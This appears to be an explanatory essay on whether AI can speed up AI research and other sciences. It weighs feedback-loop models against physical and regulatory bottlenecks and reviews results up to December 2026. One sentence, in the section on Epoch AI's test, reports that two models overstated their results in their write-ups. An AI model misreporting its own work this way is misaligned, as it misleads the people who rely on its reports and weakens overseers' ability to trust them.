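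For progress to keep accelerating, AI must become both cheaper and more capable fast enough. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of progress. If only its capability improves, a fixed stock of computers supplies the same amount of labour, spread over more tasks.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share that AI can do from METR's time horizons. Tasks vary in length, and in METR's task set each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

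Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more reliable finding is that efficiency had the weaker return in 80 per cent of the draws. Better data on how quickly models are getting cheaper to run would therefore help more than any other single measurement to settle whether AI research can keep accelerating itself.

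The high return for capability depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder and that AI can do every task up to a certain length, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests otherwise. Compared with METR's tasks, the time horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. If the work left to people is mostly hard to check, another doubling of METR's horizon may automate much less than 60 per cent of it.

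### Experiments, remaining human work and training time

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the computers needed to test their ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

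But experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and a bigger AI workforce might get better at this. It could also look for improvements that need few experiments. Whether that would be enough is unknown, and past studies of how far researchers can substitute for computing power have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

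Work that AI cannot improve could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model requires two processes whose costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at that half. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process in time. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome such obstacles, but their analysis includes automated hardware research as well as software. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

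The third obstacle is the time it takes to train a new model. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. A minimum generation time would rule out the result that the simplest equations give when r is above 1, in which AI ability becomes infinite at a particular date. Progress would come in steps, but it would not necessarily be slow. Ability could still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation may improve on the last by a larger factor.

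Chan and colleagues calculate that software efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks once progress was ten times faster. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a company could not build each improvement into a new model before the next one arrived. It could train an existing model further or use better algorithms to shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either would help. When the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model in August, the projected takeoff became somewhat slower.

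### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI does not have to do all the research before a feedback loop can begin. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current systems improve research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research productivity per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

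They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines models' results on many tests. On that scale they put the third quantity at about 6.5 and the return to research at about 1. For AI research to keep accelerating itself, one more point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

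The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times faster after models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. On this evidence the loop was not yet sustaining itself, although the gain per point has probably been rising.

The conclusion also depends on the assumed return to research. Replacing the assumed value of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models would lower the threshold to about 8 per cent, and the reported gain would just exceed it. The substitution is rough because they measure research effort by counting authors, while the calculation also needs to include computing power.

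### What tests of AI researchers measure

OpenAI estimated in November that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks, but the estimate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If all research consisted of equally long tasks of this kind, and agents did their 46 per cent instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so research would go about 1.85 times faster.

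The real multiplier could be lower, because people have to check the agents' work and redo what fails, and experiments still take time. It could be higher if agents did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. We can't tell which is true from the success rate alone. The success rate also gives a minor chore and an important discovery equal weight if they take a person the same time.

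*TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, tests judgement more directly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. This matters for the worry about scarce computing power, because better choices get more progress out of the same machines. But an advantage on eight bounded tasks does not mean that a whole company's research would go 2.3 times faster, because people there also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

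Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. The test covered only one problem, so the percentages are little evidence of the pace of research in general. They do suggest that a model that chooses good experiments within a set task may still fail to find a new method.

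METR's estimate for Anthropic comes closest to a real progress multiplier, because it starts from the company's overall pace. The share due to AI is still a guess, and progress at OpenAI on Epoch AI's index was only about a sixth faster than the longer trend. METR's estimate is still high compared with what forecasters expected a year earlier. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines hardware and software gains. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is only a doubling and covers one company, but it came more than two years before that deadline.

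## Finding what more intelligence cannot speed up

AI research is unusually easy to accelerate because nearly all of it happens on computers. In most other sciences, researchers have to wait for something, such as a culture to grow or a patient to get better or worse. How much AI can speed up a field depends on how much of the work is waiting, and on whether a cleverer researcher could avoid it.

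Amodei treats intelligence as an economist might, as one input among several. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, extra pilots add nothing. The question is then what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Answering it for a particular field means listing the steps between an idea and a usable result, and finding out how long each takes and why.

### Amodei's five limits

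Experiments have to wait for physical and biological processes. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty writes that human cells divide about once a day and *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, about every 20 minutes. Copying a piece of DNA and getting it into a cell, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.

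Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other systems are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. This motion is generally chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Measuring ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

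Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, though all of them work well technically.

Finally, there are physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the limits set by physical laws are absolute. Given time, researchers might replace a slow animal experiment with a test on cells, build a missing instrument or persuade a government to simplify its rules. Amodei expects most limits to restrict progress heavily at first and less so later. In a ten-year forecast, a workaround that takes eight years to develop will not help much.

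### Whether biology could go ten times faster

Despite these limits, Amodei expects biology to advance at least ten times faster. Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools that many researchers can use, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, better microscopes and cheap DNA sequencing. Amodei thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, and that most of the rest of biology and medicine would follow from them.

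Amodei gives several reasons to believe that a shortage of ingenuity limits these discoveries. A very small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which looks more like skill than luck. Many of the projects were small and unfashionable, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Some discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

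The history of CRISPR only partly supports this. In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, a Spanish doctoral student, noticed the same stretch of DNA repeating in a microbe's genome. According to the Future Crunch newsletter *The Room Where We Learned to Read Life*, people searched databases for years before anyone worked out what the repeats were for. AI could search a database much faster than people, but it can't find a match with a genome that nobody has sequenced. Collecting the data probably took up some of those 25 years.

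The later steps were quick. In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their paper on how CRISPR edits genes. By January 2013, two other groups had used CRISPR in mammalian cells, according to the University of California, San Francisco. A much cleverer researcher could have saved only months on that part of the work.

Repeated success is not proof of skill either, because a scientist with one famous discovery gets more money, better students and easier access to equipment for the next. Ingenuity may also be becoming less important. A July 2026 newsletter from Semafor describes a new generation of drugs that came from brute-force analysis of huge datasets instead of elegant hypotheses. AI is well suited to such analysis, but somebody has to collect the data first.

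The claim that everything else follows from the major discoveries is harder to defend. If major discoveries drive half of progress and start to come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its usual pace, overall progress is 5.5 times faster. For a tenfold speedup, major discoveries would have to come 19 times as often.

The history of DNA sequencing suggests that better tools don't bring proportional progress. McCarty notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a 140,000-fold improvement in one of the tools on Amodei's list. Biologists can now read far more DNA than they can understand. Markov Bio's *Biomedical Progress* argues that basic biology has sped up without a matching acceleration in medicine. So a tenfold rise in major discoveries is plausible, but tenfold progress in medicine needs a further argument about the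 steps between a discovery and a treatment.

### The arithmetic of a drug project

A simple formula shows how much those steps matter. If AI makes a share p of a project's time s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. If AI speeds up a share p of the time research takes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast that share becomes. A tenfold speedup therefore requires AI to compress at least 90 per cent of the time, and a fiftyfold speedup at least 98 per cent. Those figures assume that the compressed part takes no time at all. If it goes 100 times faster, the requirements rise to about 91 and 99 per cent.

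Suppose a drug project takes ten years, four to find and refine the drug and six for clinical trials, the tests on people that regulators require. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take six years, which is only 1.7 times faster. For a tenfold speedup, the project would have to take one year, including trials.

Amodei thinks clinical trials can become short enough to allow a century of progress in a decade. Much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of participants a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei considers about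 a year from start to finish fast enough for that pace of progress.

Vaccines against a fast-spreading virus can be tested quickly, because enough people in the trial soon become infected to compare the two groups. Even a highly effective drug against ageing would take decades to test if the outcome took that long to appear. Amodei suggests that AI may find better ways to predict the outcome from cells, animals or simulations. That could work, but researchers would first have to show that the predictions were reliable.

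The number of projects that finish each year can grow by more than each project speeds up. Suppose that ten of these ten-year projects start every year, so that a normal decade produces 100 drugs. AI then makes discovery instant, and the number of new projects rises to 100 a year, but trials still take six years. The 60 drugs already in trials come out over the first six years. The 40 that had not yet reached trials arrive at the end of the sixth year, and another 400 follow in the last four. The decade produces 500 drugs, five times the usual number, although no project went more than 1.7 times faster.

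Getting a century's worth of drugs, or 1,000, would require starting 225 projects each year. That would mean running more than twenty times as many trials, which would need correspondingly more patients, clinics and money unless more effective drugs allowed much smaller trials.

Parallel trials cannot replace trials that build on one another, however. A century has room for ten successive ten-year projects, each learning from the one before, but a decade has room for only one six-year trial. Parallel trials could bring most of the promised progress if medicine advances mainly by trying independent ideas, but the length of a trial sets the pace if each generation of treatments depends on what doctors learned from the last. Amodei expects each advance to need only "a few tries".

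The length of a trial depends partly on the law. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but sees human imperfections, institutions and laws as tighter constraints than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress. Cowen's post gives no detailed argument, but Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* argues that people have had creative ideas for reforming American health care and defence procurement for decades and have lacked the political will to adopt them.

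In reply to such worries, Amodei points out that doctors generally use a drug once regulators have approved it, but this does not shorten the years before approval. The Covid vaccines show that regulators can move quickly, though it took a pandemic to make them do so, and Amodei thinks approval still took several months too long.

### What very capable AI adds when some tasks stay slow

Amdahl's law leaves out one important response, which is that a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the steps that remain slow. Charles Jones's namesake, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes it. In this model a laboratory with a fixed budget has to carry out many tasks, some with machines and some with people. Its rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of r, the output of each task:

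(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ determines how far strength in one task makes up for weakness in another. When θ is 1, the total is the ordinary average, and improving only half the tasks can raise it without limit. When θ is −1, the total is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Economists measure how easily one task substitutes for another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is one half when θ is −1. When σ is below one, scarce tasks limit output.

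In an April talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Benjamin Jones gave an example that he summarized as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." A cancer project has an output of 1 on every task, and AI then makes half the tasks infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises to 2. The other half of the tasks are weak links, necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the whole project.

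The same reasoning gives a ceiling for real laboratories. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose AI made all that non-labour work infinitely productive while people did their own tasks as before. With θ at −1, removing that third of the constraint makes progress 1.5 times faster. Moving the freed third of the budget to the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5. Progress is then 2.25 times faster, and better AI could not raise it further unless it also sped up the tasks people do.

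Even that is generous, since much of the money goes on buildings, materials and instruments, and a cleverer AI does not make a centrifuge spin faster. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour work, the ceiling is 1.44. Far larger gains come from letting AI take over tasks that people do now:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speedup if all other machine work also becomes instant | Greatest speedup if half of today's machine work stays at its present speed |
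|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

Under the assumptions of the middle column, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 60 per cent of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, compared with about 10 times if it takes over 80 per cent. A wide range of abilities therefore matters more than extreme ability at a few tasks. If half of today's machine work stays slow, AI would have to take over about 78 per cent of human tasks for tenfold progress, and fiftyfold progress would be impossible on a fixed budget.

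These figures depend heavily on θ. If θ is −0.5 instead of −1, AI needs to take over only about 30 per cent of human tasks for a tenfold speedup under the middle column's assumptions. The value of −1 is typical of the hundreds of fields that Ahmadpoor and Jones studied in 2019, but they estimated it from how people combine in teams. It is unknown whether the same number describes machines that replace people.

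Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a large statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced thousands of times faster. This is good evidence that speeding up a few tasks does little to speed up research overall. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also choose the questions, design the studies and interpret the results, because no earlier machine took over most of a researcher's work.

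### Ways round the slow steps

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research, but argue that they won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. One of their reasons is that total progress is an average over fields, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. This is compatible with Benjamin Jones's model, which concerns the tasks within a single project, because a proof in number theory doesn't have to wait for a drug trial. But their argument is about technology in general, so new cancer treatments could still arrive slowly even if it is right.

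They also expect simulations to replace many physical experiments, in fields from materials science to the study of how drugs move through the body. Replacing experiments on cells is still some way off. McCarty says biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. Researchers are trying to build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to stand in for a real one, but they need many more measurements of living cells first. Simulation could eventually remove a limit on biology, but experiments would first become even more important than they are now.

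Choosing experiments better could help sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning them and analysing the results. If one drug candidate in ten succeeded in trials, for example, and better predictions raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

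MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply their estimate of the research effort required by ten to allow for all these physical limits. This is the weakest part of their case, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, progress has a maximum speed even with infinite thinking. Their forecasts imply thousands of times more research effort than necessary, but if Jones is right about a field, that surplus would not help it.

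Their remaining reply is that more laboratories, equipment and labor would raise the limit. AI systems could first direct people to run more experiments, and robots could take over later. McCarty doubts that robots will do this soon, because biology experiments often fail for obscure reasons. One London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film without being told to look for it.

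If robots did become that capable, they could also build more robots and equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an industry could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and most output went into building more of them, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories are useless without workers.

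The only new technology this result requires is AI that can do people's cognitive work and control machines, and automation need not be complete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling when p is 95 per cent.

The early years would be slower, because there are few robots today and not enough machine tools to build many more. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic, arguing that AI-directed human workers alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, and Binder's accounts more fully for the time needed to build power stations and factories.

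On Binder's figures, most of the new laboratories would arrive in the second half of a ten-year period. They would allow many more experiments at the same time, but would not supply volunteers for trials or make human cells divide faster.

### Five fields compared

The limits differ so much between fields that a single research multiplier for science would not mean much.

| Field | What a project has to wait for | What could shorten the wait |
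|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very little besides thinking and computing | Automatic checking of proofs |
| Software | Computing time, and tests with real users | Smaller and better-chosen tests |
| Materials | Making samples, testing them and learning to manufacture them | Simulation and automated laboratories |
| Medicine | Cell cultures, animal tests and clinical trials | Stronger drugs, better predictions and parallel trials |
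| Particle physics | New accelerators and enough collisions | Faster construction, and new analysis of old data |

Mathematics has the fewest obstacles to faster research, and AI systems have already begun to solve long-standing open problems there. Software has the next fewest. Benjamin Jones disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about much else, but all three expect the largest gains in fields like these two. But software that works with people or older systems still needs real-world testing, and AI research needs large amounts of computing power for experiments.

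Materials science is a mixed case. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew of, Benjamin Jones said in the San Francisco Fed talk. But somebody still has to make each material and find out whether it is useful. Samples are usually much faster to test than drugs, so robots and extra laboratories could help more here than in medicine.

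AI can already help a great deal with particular steps in medicine. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts data-rich biology with physics, which has few unexplained observations to work from. It also finds that AI helps more with design, as with the protein-structure program AlphaFold, than with finding new questions. A tenfold rise in promising drug candidates therefore seems much more likely than a tenfold cut in the time from idea to approved treatment.

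Particle physics probably has the least to gain in the short run, because its researchers share a handful of large machines, and testing a thousand new theories would still require time on those same machines. Medical researchers with more candidate treatments, by contrast, can run more trials at once, given enough money and volunteers.

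## Checking the claim against what AI has done for science so far

If waiting is what holds most sciences back, AI should speed up mathematics first and medicine last. The record up to December 2026 broadly fits that prediction, but output (papers, proofs and computer code) has to be judged separately from discoveries and from benefits to people. Output changes within months, but it can take years to recognise a discovery and longer for anyone to benefit from it. The lack of cures so far is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the research of 2026.

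### Papers and the people who write them

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) from three repositories, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and compared its word choices with the original human wording. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted, then compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar non-adopters.

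Adopters produced about 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 per cent more on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Much of the increase probably came from easier writing. Scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43 and 89 per cent, depending on the repository, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

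The extra papers may not have been as good as the rest. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Polished writing used to suggest that an author had taken care, and Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that it now often hides weak work.

They also acknowledge that their figures may not measure the effect of AI alone. People may start using a language model just when they have a lot to write up, and the method detects adoption only when a paper appears. The models were also much weaker than today's. But even if AI caused the whole increase, the largest average multiplier for any of the three repositories is 1.6, and it applies to the number of papers.

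The gap between users and non-users is bigger for an older kind of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences since 1980, when most scientific AI consisted of programs that find patterns in data. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as non-users and received 4.84 times as many citations. Ambitious and well-funded scientists were probably quicker to take up AI, so the tools can't explain the whole gap, but AI users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers.

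The same study is the main source of the worry that AI narrows science. Hao and colleagues placed papers on a map, with similar papers close together, and measured how much of the map a random batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers, apparently because AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. They describe this as a contraction in the topics that science studies. But AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and a difference between two sets of papers does not show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than before. The adopters in Kusumegi and colleagues' study also cited newer and less famous work than they had before, and more books.

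If individuals are producing so much more, total output should eventually rise faster. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) looked for this in arXiv's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in the repository's main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years. Elsewhere, growth had accelerated only slightly, if at all, and only recently. Authors who were already publishing before 2020 had their names on more papers, but mostly because they were joining larger teams. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was almost flat.

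Papers did not contain more theorems either. Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs, reasoning that authors who checked their work with AI would have caught the errors AI can find. If anything, the error rate rose in 2025.

These results can be reconciled with Kusumegi and colleagues'. If a quarter of authors each wrote 36 per cent more papers, the total would rise by only 9 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. Larger teams would also raise each author's paper count without raising the total. Neither study covers the second half of 2026, when mathematics changed greatly.

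### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. By one ranking, the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

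Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function follow a simple pattern, which would determine how closely the count of prime numbers matches mathematicians' estimates. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any of the unsolved ones would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

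Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about the limits of calculation. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Good shortcuts exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, the proof rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

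An informal exercise that Zvi quotes gives a rough estimate of the research multiplier. Will Depue asked two AI models to rank the mathematical discoveries of the previous three years. In one model's top hundred, 87 came from AI, including 59 from the October release alone. People produced the other 13, a little over four a year. Even if the AI results had been spread over a full year, AI's rate would have been about twenty times that of people. The figure is only indicative, because AI models did the ranking and did it on release day, but it would have to be badly wrong for the multiplier to be below ten.

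This multiplier is for solved problems, many of which had been open for decades, so the pace could drop once the accessible ones are gone. There was little sign of that by late November. The October release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the full version followed within seven weeks.

### What mathematicians still had to do

People chose at least some of the problems and, in the most important case, the approach. In an account quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the real problem, after which Claude went far ahead. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments.

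Computers did some of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent specialists confirmed it within a day. Only about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts without Lean proofs because a sign error in one undermined all three. It corrected another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

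Even with Lean, someone has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. The specialists did this for the Riemann hypothesis. For OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, a Cambridge team found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the team's leader thinks the code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

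Mathematicians are taking much longer to understand the Riemann proof than to check it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that mathematicians know it is correct without knowing what it is. Working that out could take months or years. Many had expected a proof to require a new theory that could also help with other problems. It is too early to tell whether this proof contains one.

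Practical use is even further away. One of OpenAI's October results is a new method for matrix multiplication, which accounts for a large share of the world's computing. The number of steps it needs grows with the 2.25th power of the matrix's width, compared with about the 2.37th power for the previous record, so doubling the width multiplies the steps by 4.8 instead of 5.2. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that no method can achieve a lower power. But nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster on a real computer.

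### Laboratory science

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why AI has not produced comparable results in biology. A program can check a mathematical answer almost for free, whereas a biomedical test is costly and often answers only part of the question.

Two AI systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 illustrate the difference. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank them in a tournament. In one test it listed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Geekweek's *Agenci AI rewolucjonizują chemię. Badacze w laboratorium łapią się za głowy*, researchers tested five of them on cells, and three worked. Co-Scientist also suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a treatment for liver scarring. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science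 Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the drug reduced one kind of disease-related change by 91 per cent in miniature livers grown in a laboratory.

Three out of five is a good rate, but people made the final selection, and there was no comparison with five drugs chosen by specialists working alone. Co-Scientist also independently produced a hypothesis about how bacteria resist antibiotics that human researchers had already reached but not published. This is good evidence that it can produce a useful idea, though the hypothesis added no new knowledge.

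Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. Its developers applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results. One of the drugs was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios* says nobody had proposed it for this disease before, and it did increase the clearing of debris in retinal cells.

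Most drugs that work in cells never become treatments. These results shorten the search for a candidate, but the candidate must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Choosing drugs that regulators have already approved for another use helps, because doctors know a good deal about their safety.

Another Google system, Empirical Research Assistance, writes scientific software, and its results look more like those in mathematics. It produced 14 models for predicting Covid hospital admissions that outperformed the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also developed 40 methods of analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard. In both cases a computer could score thousands of attempts without waiting for an experiment.

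*Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025) shows that long automated investigations tend to go wrong when they interpret evidence. It describes a system that takes a dataset and a goal and works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who checked statements from the system's reports judged 79 per cent accurate. The figure was about 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis, but only about 58 per cent for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needed three such interpretations to be right would hold about one time in five.

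Kosmos's academic partners estimated that a single run did as much work as they would have done in six months, or roughly a thousand working hours. That would be at least an eightyfold speedup for analysis and reading. That figure excludes the time needed to collect the data beforehand and to find out afterwards which interpretations are wrong. Models newer than those in Kosmos would probably make fewer mistakes, but no comparable check gives an error rate for a 2026 system.

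### Benefits in screening and weather forecasting

Some of the best evidence that AI already helps people comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent, so the same staff could read nearly 1.8 times as many.

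It is less certain whether this saves lives. Cancers that doctors found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also had to wait for those cancers to appear before counting them, however quickly the AI read the scans.

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within days. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to early September 2026, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days.

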